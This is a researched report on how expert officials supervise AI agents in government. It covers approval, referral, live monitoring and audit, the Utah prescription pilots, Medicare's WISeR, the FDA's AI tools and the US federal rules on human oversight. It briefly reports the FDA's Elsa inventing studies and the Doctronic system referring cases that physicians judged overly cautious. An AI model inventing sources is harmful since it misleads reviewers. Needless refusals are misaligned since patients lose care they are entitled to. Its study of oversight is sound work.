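# How subject matter experts supervise AI agents in government, and whether it works

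## What does it mean for an expert to supervise a government AI agent?

Public agencies have started to give AI agents parts of their high-volume work, such as deciding benefit claims, answering requests for documents and processing safety reports. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to take several steps toward a goal without being told each one. As a safeguard, agencies assign a subject matter expert, someone who knows a field such as benefits law, medicine or tax well enough to judge whether the agent's work is right. Supervising here means keeping the agent's errors from reaching the public, or finding and repairing them afterwards.

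People use the word "agent" loosely. In Government Technology's *What Is Agentic AI?*, the consultant Kate O'Neill counts any system that makes one decision or takes one action on a person's behalf, which includes a smart thermostat. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) defines agents more narrowly, as systems that pursue broad goals with some autonomy and change things in the world. It separates them from four other types of government system, which are rules that programmers write by hand, statistical models whose logic an expert can inspect, models too complex to inspect, and general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. These distinctions matter because findings about one type often don't hold for another. Among 91 much-cited papers from 2019 to 2025, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31% opened with one kind of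 system and then studied a different kind, while 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support.

US federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", under the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29. The new name covers the same technologies. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the legal definition still includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set, so a simple risk score and an autonomous agent both count as SI. Existing laws and older documents keep the old term, and the FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, warns visitors to its website that they may see both.

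### One application, from arrival to payment

In an invented but ordinary case, a warehouse worker loses her job and applies for unemployment benefit. The agent reads her form and the dismissal letter she attached, then looks up her earnings in the tax records. It finds a four-month gap and writes to ask her about it, and she replies with a letter from a hospital. The agent reads it, applies the contribution rules, works out a weekly amount and drafts a decision with reasons. Depending on the permissions the agency has set, it then either places the draft in a caseworker's queue or issues the decision and orders the payment. The agent asked about the gap without being told to by an official, and handled the hospital letter without a programmer having written a step for it.

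Most older systems did much less. A decision-support score is a number or recommendation that an official receives before deciding. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, using a fairly simple statistical formula fitted to past child welfare records. The number has no effect until somebody acts on it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A score is only a prediction or recommendation, while an agent with enough permissions can also make the decision and execute it.

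The first difference for the supervisor is that an agent takes many actions. Someone checking a score has only one number to question, while an agent's mistake may be in any of the lookups, letters or inferences it used. If the agent misreads the hospital letter, the calculation that follows and the reasons in the draft will be consistent with the misreading, so the whole file will look in order.

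An agent with access to records and to the applicant can also disclose something from the tax file, or demand a document that the applicant has no duty to provide, before there is any decision for an expert to review. It can work on many files at once and finish the office part of each in minutes, so an agency can easily produce drafts faster than its experts can read them. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that checking results afterwards is no longer enough, and that agencies need to be able to monitor and stop an agent while it is running.

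In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that, as of late 2026, public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. METR usually measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time.

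Progress on METR's time-horizon measure carries over only partly to casework. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the test tasks as "cleaner" than real jobs, which tend to involve other people and have no automatic scoring, and notes that agents did worse on messier tasks. The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, which would be useless to a benefits office, and measuring it at 99% would take many more tasks, according to METR. As of June 2026, Rystrøm and colleagues knew of no evaluation that accurately captures how well agents do administrative work. An agency that puts an agent on unemployment claims therefore has good reason to expect it to be competent, but little basis for predicting where it will fail.

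### Why government is different

The applicant in the example cannot take her claim to a competing unemployment office, so the agency does not risk losing customers when it automates badly, as a shop would. Its pressure to decide well comes from the law instead. In most democracies an agency must give reasons for a decision that seriously affects someone, treat like cases alike, and let the person object or appeal, though the exact duties differ by country. Each of these duties makes the expert's work harder than quality control in a company. A language model can write a fluent explanation of a refusal, but Rystrøm and colleagues point out that such text does not necessarily reflect the actual basis of the output, so an expert who signs the letter needs to have checked the reasons as well as the result. Unequal treatment shows only when many decisions are compared, so an expert cannot detect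 it from a single file. An appeal helps only those who make one, and a person who has just lost her income may not have the time or the confidence.

### The expert and the expert's colleagues

Several people in an agency could claim to oversee an agent, but they see different things. An engineer can confirm that the agent opened the hospital letter and that every database query succeeded, without knowing whether a hospital stay excuses a gap in contributions. The compliance officer knows whether the agency may lawfully process medical letters, but typically approves the system without seeing the case. A line manager assigns the work, sets the targets and answers for the unit's output. Only the subject matter expert is there because they know whether a hospital stay counts under this particular benefit. In a small office one person may hold two of these jobs, but each job still requires different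 knowledge.

For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal). Data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility were each overseen by a dedicated unit or individual, often with a right of veto. These overseers got involved when specific events called for it, such as a new project or a new kind of data, and their oversight mostly ended once they had approved a system. Project teams described the relationship as adversarial, and some admitted to trimming a project before the compliance unit could see it.

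Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents will strain this arrangement because they generate events constantly, and a separate unit cannot consult on each one. They conclude that responsibility has to move toward the departments that do the work. They want monitoring tools that an agency can give either to technical staff or to subject matter experts, because existing tools tend to mix the two kinds of oversight on one screen and most caseworkers have no use for technical metrics. The reasoning seems sound, but the evidence is thin. Six people, all recruited through a course on AI in the public sector, described the oversight of ordinary digital projects, and what they said about agents was mostly expectation. The interviewees also said that staff outside the digital units already had heavy workloads and saw overseeing imperfect tools as one more burden, which could make the proposal hard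 to carry out.

### Edge cases

The strongest reason to want an expert available is the edge case, meaning a case that the agent's rules, training or tests did not cover well. Even if an agent is right on 98 claims in 100, its accuracy on those claims is no guide to how it will handle a claim unlike any of them.

Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a programmer who writes a rule refusing a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule looks neutral, but it can deny the benefit to women who have been on maternity leave, because their leave looks the same in the data as unemployment. A benefits expert who reads such a file would see the problem at once, but the software would not flag it, because it applied the rule correctly.

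*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the other example, traffic enforcement in the Netherlands. Until 1990, a driver caught speeding on a road with a missing speed sign could explain this to the public prosecutor, who could reduce the fine if the story was convincing. The country then moved traffic offences into administrative law and let cameras and computers issue fines based only on the excess speed. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign, and the collection agency had no staff equipped to consider one.

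Both examples concern rules that programmers wrote by hand, and an agent might well do better with them. It can read a letter that mentions a baby or a missing sign, while a form with fixed boxes has no place for such details. It is much harder to predict whether the agent will notice that the letter matters, because agents do well at some tasks and badly at others in ways that don't match how difficult people find them. In the traffic case, an expert who spots the missing sign but has no legal power to change the fine cannot stop it from going out, and a better model would not fix that.

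### Four supervisory jobs

Agencies use the phrase "human oversight" for at least four different jobs. An expert may approve each output before it takes effect. An expert may take the cases that the agent passes on, a step called referral. An expert may watch the agent's activity live and stop it when something looks wrong. Or an expert may audit finished work, usually a sample of it. In any of these jobs, the expert can override the agent by replacing what it proposed or did with a human decision, which may itself be wrong.

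Policy documents more often use the terms human in, on or over the loop. A person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop watches and steps in when needed, and a person over the loop sets goals and reviews overall results. The two vocabularies correspond fairly well, except that referral splits the caseload and so doesn't match any single one of these terms.

| Job | When the expert acts | Position | What can slip past |
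|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | Before anything takes effect | In the loop | Errors the expert reads and accepts |
| Taking referred cases | When the agent passes a case on | In the loop for those cases only | Errors in cases the agent kept |
| Watching live activity | While the agent works | On the loop | Errors that look like normal activity |
| Auditing finished work | After the decision | Over the loop | Harm already done, and files outside the sample |

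The choice of supervisory job makes a practical difference to the warehouse worker. With approval, a caseworker reads the draft in her case before she does. With referral, a caseworker sees it only if the agent treats the hospital letter as unusual. Someone watching live would probably see a routine exchange of letters. An auditor might not reach her file until the spring, if at all.

Most of these kinds of supervision are older than computers. Bovens and Zouridis describe how welfare offices used to control their front-line staff. A superior had to sign decisions, special adjudicating officials handled unusual cases, legal staff checked welfare decisions before they took effect, and citizens could lodge objections afterwards. Approval and referral come directly from these practices, and auditing is more loosely based on them. Live watching has no close equivalent among them, perhaps because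 clerks worked too slowly to need it.

### From the front desk to the system designer

The history of Dutch student grants is a reason to doubt that approval is the safest of the four jobs. In the 1960s, officials at the State Student Grants Department had wide discretion, meaning freedom to decide within the law. They knew many of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary. They once decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department, after seeing a student arrive by car, concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

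The department began using computers in the middle of that decade, at first to store data and print letters. Each step it automated forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for every grant, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, they no longer had to approve each decision. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected.

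Discretion had moved to system designers and legal specialists, who decided what a vague term in the law meant and which definition of income to use, and made each choice once for every student. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy. They see benefits in the change. The sewing and the car could no longer count against anyone, and they cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. But a designer's error affects every student, and an administrative court rejected the way the grant system's designers had interpreted the rules on travel expenses.

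This account is about hand-coded rules, and it describes how two organisations changed without measuring how many errors the officials at the button let through. Part of it still applies to agents. Those officials were in the same position as an expert who approves an agent's drafts today, and they were exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. The account fits agents less well on the question of who holds discretion. Some discretion now lies with the staff who write the agent's instructions, set its permissions and choose when it must refer a case. Some lies outside the agency, since an outside company usually trains the underlying model and the agency cannot fully inspect or control that training. And some has returned to the individual file, where the agent itself decides which gap to ask about, as it did with the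 warehouse worker. An expert who only reads finished drafts has no say in the instructions or the training, and sees the agent's choices within a file only if the agency keeps a record of them.

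## Where do governments pair agents with experts, and what have they reported?

Most of what governments have reported about experts supervising AI agents comes from officials' statements, and few measurements support it. Two American trials are partial exceptions. In Utah, physicians have recorded how often they agree with an AI system that renews prescriptions. In Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 or disabled, researchers have measured how much the use of certain treatments fell after companies began reviewing them with AI.

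### How much AI the US government uses

FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports about 3,600 uses of AI across roughly 40 agencies in the 2025 federal inventory, nearly 70% more than the year before. Most were pilots or had not yet started, and agencies had retired about 9%. Part of the growth comes from a change in counting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to new reporting requirements that brought in research projects. Excluding NASA, the total still grew by about 1,000.

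The total shows that AI is spreading through government, but the inventory covers every type of AI, and FedScoop gives no separate figure for agents. The inventory also excludes the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's audit office, the department had 378 AI uses in February 2026, and the uses GAO examined included agents.

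Agencies labelled 12% of the inventory's entries high-impact AI, the federal label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. They listed another 110 uses as presumed high-impact but decided after closer assessment that these were not, often on the grounds that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Having an expert sign off can therefore affect how an agency classifies a system, as well as how well it works.

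The table lists seven arrangements from 2025 and 2026, roughly in order of how much an expert sees before the system acts.

| Arrangement | What the system does | Expert and supervisory job | What brings in a person | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, Utah | Renews existing prescriptions | Company physicians: approval at first, auditing later, referral throughout | Every request at first; later a sample, or the system's own rules | Agreement rates and safety flags |
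| Nolla Health, Utah | Prescribes acne creams and gels | Physicians: approval at first, auditing later | The first 100 patients; later weekly and monthly checks | None |
| WISeR, Medicare | Checks treatment requests against coverage rules | Clinicians: approval of refusals | A request the software does not clear | Fall in use of services; no error rates |
| FDA, records | Blacks out confidential text before release | Disclosure experts: job unclear | Unclear | An accuracy figure from officials |
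| FDA, safety reports | Processes reports of harm from medical products | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| Motor carrier agency (plan) | Asks carriers for documents | Nobody approves each request | Unclear | None |
| United Arab Emirates (plan) | Runs half of government services | Unclear | Unclear | None |

### Utah: physicians check the first batch

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system instead of a doctor's office. Doctronic, a private company, owns the system, and the state permits and watches its use. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company is fully responsible for monitoring the system, and the state's permission is not an endorsement. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes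 the system as an autonomous AI agent. The state has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows the contract.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes how the system works. The patient confirms that they are in Utah, and the system looks up their prescription history and asks clinical questions. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. The patient pays $4. The system can renew about 190 common drugs, excluding injections, ADHD medicines and painkillers prone to misuse. It cannot start a new drug or change a treatment.

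In phase one, a physician must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. To leave that phase, the system must complete at least 250 refills in each of nine drug classes, according to Deseret News (2026). KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) explains that physicians would then check decisions after the system has made them. Accounts differ on how many they would check. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the next 1,000 requests in each class, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a 10% sample. In every phase, the system also refers cases to a clinician under its own rules, for example when a patient needs new laboratory tests.

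The trial was still in phase one in August 2026, so the published results do not cover the system acting alone, and they may not for some time. The threshold of 250 refills for each of nine classes adds up to 2,250, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September. If the threshold counts completed renewals, the 12-month agreement will run out well before every class reaches it.

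In May, the state published results for the pilot's first five months, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* breaks them down. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to physicians. Physicians accepted about 65 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, on the other 6 or 7. They thought about 19 of the 28 referrals were warranted and the other 9 or so were too cautious.

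Doctronic publicly reports a higher figure, 97% agreement. Fierce Healthcare explains that this figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians accepted it, and that the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information. Because no one rechecked the renewals the first physician had accepted, the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. Before the launch, the company told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those were urgent care cases, not prescription renewals.

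Both rates are also limited because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it had failed to ask. Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, need regular blood tests to be safe. Nonalgorithmic cites a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can see a patient's test results or a doctor's notes. The paper warns that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

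Journalists obtained figures from the state, summarised by Nonalgorithmic, that cover 2,317 requests from January to September. Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If those 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, the rate is a little over 2 in 100. Doctronic reports no adverse events. That is encouraging about the AI and physicians working together, but physicians in phase one can stop a bad renewal before it goes out, so it does not show what would have happened to the patients in those 13 cases without the check. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state.

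The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had no say before the launch, asked the state in April to suspend the trial. It wrote that each refill requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. That is a fair defence of phase one, but not of the later phases, which remove that review.

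The state has also taken several medicines off the trial's list over safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeat, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, thinks the system has been too cautious so far, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning would make the existing agreement rates a weaker guide, since they were measured before the change. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months into the trial, reported no robust evidence of benefits yet, because the office had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It also mentioned an outside test that found possible weaknesses when users deliberately try to trick the system.

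Utah has since gone further. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions there that are written by an AI instead of a clinician, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Patients scan their faces with an app, and the AI grades the acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the AI sends it. For the next 400, a physician reviews the prescriptions weekly, after they are sent. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month. This time the company met with the licensing board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

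Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two more trials that the state announced the same day, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor exercise plans. Both begin with a licensed professional checking the AI's work. None of the three trials has published results.

### Medicare: clinicians check the refusals

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, is a six-year federal trial that began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers more than a dozen treatments that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor can either ask for approval before giving one of these treatments or face a review after treatment and before payment.

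Six private companies, one for each state, use AI to check the requests against Medicare's coverage rules. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that only a licensed clinician may recommend that Medicare refuse to pay. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, quotes Cohere Health, the company for Texas, as saying that its technology automates approvals and never denies care. The expert therefore approves refusals. At a company that works as Cohere describes, no expert would check a request that the software wrongly approves.

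The companies' software may not count as an agent. When it flags a request and a clinician then decides, it works much like an older decision-support system, so WISeR is better evidence about the reviewer's position than about what agents can do.

The companies must supply the clinicians who validate the software's findings, according to Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reports that Medicare pays each company a percentage of the savings from denied claims, but also penalises inappropriate decisions and high rates of appeal. A clinician who overturns a denial therefore reduces the company's income in the short run, and it is unknown whether the penalties are large enough to offset that.

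The best measurement so far comes from a research letter in *JAMA* by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). They used more than 310 million patient records to compare the six trial states with the rest of the country, before the trial and during its first six months. Relative to the other states, steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the care patients did not get was wasteful or necessary.

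The fall is also hard to attribute to AI. Traditional Medicare had rarely required advance approval, so WISeR introduced the paperwork and the software at the same time. Some doctors may have stopped requesting approval because of the paperwork, and a system run entirely by people could have had the same effect.

Reports from the six states suggest that much of the trouble was ordinary administrative failure. The trial began about seven months after it was announced. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that companies were still adding features to their software in the spring, and describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records and obtained about 1,800 pages. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use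 amid public backlash*, they show that Medicare's administrators asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or corrective plans within the first three months. An executive at an Ohio urology practice estimated that answers took two weeks, compared with the 72 hours proposed for the trial.

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests in Texas were approved on the first try. That figure doesn't show whether the error rate is high or low, because we don't know how many of the remaining requests deserved refusal. Doctors in Washington State told the *Seattle Times* of blanket denials and of appeals that take weeks, Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*. The Medicare agency says the model aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. GAO found in May that the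 agency should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it, and some members now want to roll it back.

The published figures don't show how often clinicians reject a refusal that the software suggests, or how often an appeal then proves the clinicians right. Those two rates would settle whether the supervision works.

### The Food and Drug Administration: agents in several kinds of work

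The FDA uses AI in drug review, inspections, record requests and safety monitoring, and its officials have described what the AI does in much more detail than how staff check it. Its main tool is Elsa, which helps staff read, write and summarise. Much of this AI is closer to a chatbot than to an agent, and the supervising expert is in effect the scientist who asked for the summary and must decide whether to rely on it.

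Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, said that regular use of generative AI had risen from about 1% of staff in early 2025 to above 80%, and that some ten-day administrative tasks took 20 minutes in early pilots. His figures don't measure accuracy. The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* reports that several employees told CNN in the summer of 2025 that Elsa regularly invented studies and misrepresented research. Walsh acknowledged that it could make things up, as other language models do. Invented studies are a serious problem for busy reviewers because they look real until someone tries to find them.

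The agency has since moved to a newer version, Elsa 4.0. At a 2026 conference, officials described connections to the agency's databases that leave an audit trail, and an automated test that checks AI outputs against the agency's own data. The law firm Skadden, which summarised the conference, does not report how often the new version invents studies, so it is unclear how far the staff complaints from 2025 still apply.

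Skadden also reports that, according to FDA official Steven Musser, an AI tool asked about a substance may report that 100 papers find it dangerous and three do not, without assessing whether the three were the better studies. Answers can also vary from one query to the next. The agency employs toxicologists to weigh conflicting studies, but a summary that only counts papers gives them little basis for doing so.

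The FDA uses AI to black out companies' confidential information in documents it releases under the Freedom of Information Act. Elsa also helps staff work out whether a company has publicly acknowledged an application, which affects what the agency can release. Disclosure experts used to do these tasks by hand. Officials report 98% accuracy for the redaction, but Skadden's summary does not explain what they counted or whether an expert still reads every page. If the figure refers to individual passages, a release with 500 of them would contain about ten mistakes. A requester can challenge a passage that the AI wrongly blacked out, but the agency cannot take back a trade secret once it has released it.

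The clearest use of agents at the FDA is in safety monitoring. In December 2025 the agency announced plans to expand agents in product reviews, inspections and administration (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). In April 2026 agents from the supplier ThinkTrends began working on adverse-event reports, which are accounts of harm that may have come from a drug or other medical product (Deswal, 2026, *ThinkTrends’ Agentic AI Goes Live At FDA*). There are no published outcome data for this work. There is also no public account of what makes an agent pass a report to a safety expert, which matters more here than in most offices because a report that warns of a new danger is likely to be an edge case.

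The FDA is further behind in using AI for inspections. Musser called an inspection driven entirely by AI theoretical for now, although a pilot that began in May 2026 uses AI to pick low-risk facilities for a shorter visit. Officials also acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about drug advertising, after saying publicly that they did not use it for enforcement. By July 2026, Walsh had left, as had the acting chief information officer and the commissioner who pushed for AI. Bilodeau quotes the regulatory strategist Tala Fakhouri as saying that the leadership and governance of agency-wide AI are now unclear.

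### Plans that leave the expert out of single decisions

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates US trucking and bus companies, carries out about 500,000 inspections a year and believes that many fraudulent carriers escape them. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports that the agency is considering using agents for low-risk tasks, such as writing to a carrier to request its documents. Ankur Saini, the agency's technology chief, wants people out of the loop for this work because they would slow it down. Saini still expects the agency to explain its decisions, and would hand only "benign" ones to agents.

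This is still a plan, with no results yet. A request for documents is a sensible place to start because an official can later correct a mistaken one. But responding takes the carrier time, and an agent that picks the wrong companies could send many letters before anyone notices. Someone would have to audit which companies the agent writes to, and the plan as reported does not assign that job.

Other federal officials at the same conference were more reluctant. Tiffany Swygert of the agency that runs Medicare said its work was too complex for AI to replace people, and an Energy Department director said her centre would always keep a human involved.

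The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2026 that it would run half of its government services on AI agents within two years. The government describes the AI as an "executive partner" that analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time, without human intervention. This description rules out having an expert approve each decision. It could still allow people to handle difficult cases the AI refers to them, or to audit decisions afterwards, but it is unclear who would do either.

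This account of the plan comes from Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, who call the plan reckless. They point out that the government will judge ministries on how fast they adopt AI and how well they master it. This gives ministries a reason to count services moved to agents, but little reason to count wrong decisions. The critics' evidence of harm, such as the Dutch childcare benefit scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, comes from older automated systems, so it only partly applies to agents. Their argument about scale is more applicable, since an agent can repeat one misreading across thousands of cases. The two-year plan runs until April 2028 and has no outcome data yet.

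## What does the law require of the human supervisor?

Most rules on automated decisions in public agencies call for a person who has training and the authority to step in. None of the main American, EU, British or Canadian rules requires an agency to measure how many of the system's errors that person catches. The rules differ more on whether an official's signature makes an automated decision count as a human one.

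### The US federal memo

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the rules for US federal agencies that use AI. Russell Vought issued the memorandum, which officials usually call M-25-21, as head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The memorandum's strictest duties apply only to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people.

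A use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Deciding benefit claims, detecting fraud in government services and allocating care under public insurance are among the uses that count as high-impact unless an official explains in writing why they are not. But a footnote makes an exception where the AI's output is not actually a principal basis for the decision, so a system may fall outside the category if an official really decides on other grounds.

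For high-impact AI, agencies must periodically train operators on the particular system so that they can interpret and act on its output and manage the risks. Agencies must also assess the operators, though Vought does not specify what to measure. An agency could test whether its caseworkers notice wrong drafts, or quiz them at the end of an online course.

The next duty is to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suitable for the use. The agency decides nearly everything else, including how many cases one person may handle and whether that person must know the field. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. A person does not have to approve every action in advance. Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act too quickly to wait for a person, and asks the agency to find another form of oversight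 in such cases. People affected by a decision should have access to a timely human review and an appeal, when appropriate.

Agencies must also test high-impact AI before using it and monitor it afterwards. A colleague who did not help develop the AI must review the impact assessment. The tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency could reasonably take that to mean testing the agent and its human supervisor together, but it can comply by testing the agent alone.

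One of the two ways around these duties is an exemption for pilots. A pilot qualifies if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer has certified it, and people can opt in or out where possible. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. Langevin (2026) notes in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the Biden administration's 2024 memo did not have this exemption, and that the new memo also dropped an opt-out for people affected by AI decisions. The exemption could matter a lot because most of the AI uses in the 2025 inventory were pilots or had not yet started.

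The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it each year and publish a summary.

M-25-21 covers AI that federal agencies use or that others use on their behalf, including AI made by companies. It does not cover state governments acting on their own, so Utah's prescription trials fall outside it. It also does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, such as the Dutch system for speeding fines, however serious its effects. The memo creates no rights for the public, so a person whose claim an agent wrongly refuses would have to challenge the refusal under another law.

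### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the safeguards in place for each high-impact use of AI or stop that use. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 high-impact uses in operation, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department reported full compliance, but it classed only one tool, which removes personal information from documents, as high-impact.

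Other agencies' records matched their statements less well. A NASA spokesperson said proper guardrails were in place for the agency's one high-impact use, but its inventory showed that monitoring protocols were unfinished and that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

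Two agencies reclassified AI systems as not high-impact, so the systems no longer need the safeguards. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. These changes may well be correct, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision, but outsiders have only the agency's description to judge by. Waivers were much rarer. FedScoop found one in use, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review.

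When the article appeared, the departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not replied or posted updated inventories. Health and Human Services includes the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare, and Transportation includes the motor carrier regulator, so several of the most relevant federal projects were missing from the public record at the deadline.

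According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined five high-impact AI systems that help the IRS select its workload. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the assessments for the other three followed guidance older than M-25-21. Staff said they had checked the quality of the data for all five systems, but they had records of the testing for only one. The IRS agreed to complete the assessments by November 2026. The missing records make it hard to show how well the systems work.

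No later order appears to have changed the supervisor's duties. OMB's list of memoranda up to June 24, 2026 contains no successor to M-25-21. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added contract terms for language models and a way for staff to report outputs that breach its principles, but it concerns purchasing and lapses after two years. Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) points out that the September 2026 "Super Intelligence" order leaves older documents such as M-25-21 unchanged.

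### When a hiring official's review counts

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) gives the fullest official account of what "principal basis" means. Scott Kupor directs the federal Office of Personnel Management and thinks agencies have been too slow to use AI in hiring. His memo of August 27 lists four uses that are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a final offer, and analysing completed hiring as a whole.

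Evaluating job applicants is the contentious use, because M-25-21 presumes that AI used to screen them is high-impact. Kupor argues that the presumption no longer holds if an official reviews the application itself and reaches a conclusion that the record supports independently of the AI's summary. If officials in practice approve outputs without reading the record, or copy the AI's reasons for rejecting an applicant, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact. The same applies if AI alone produces a score that no official can trace to the application, even if an official certifies the score.

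This is a better test than asking whether a human signed, but it is hard to apply because an official who reads the whole file and agrees with the summary issues much the same decision as one who reads only the summary. Kupor asks for officials to record their reasons in the file, for sampling and quality checks on eligibility screening, and for agencies to reconsider the label if audits show the review is not working as documented. If the two memos conflict, M-25-21 still controls.

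Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the result. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), he argues that summaries and recommendations about a candidate will heavily influence the decision, yet the safeguards won't apply to the tool. His objection has force because the agency can drop high-impact testing, operator training and monitoring on the assumption that officials review independently, although those measures are the most likely to reveal that they don't. Most of these hiring tools produce summaries or scores, so the memo is mainly about decision support. If an agent also chose which documents to request, an independent reviewer would have to consider what is missing from the file as well as read what is in it.

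### The EU's AI Act

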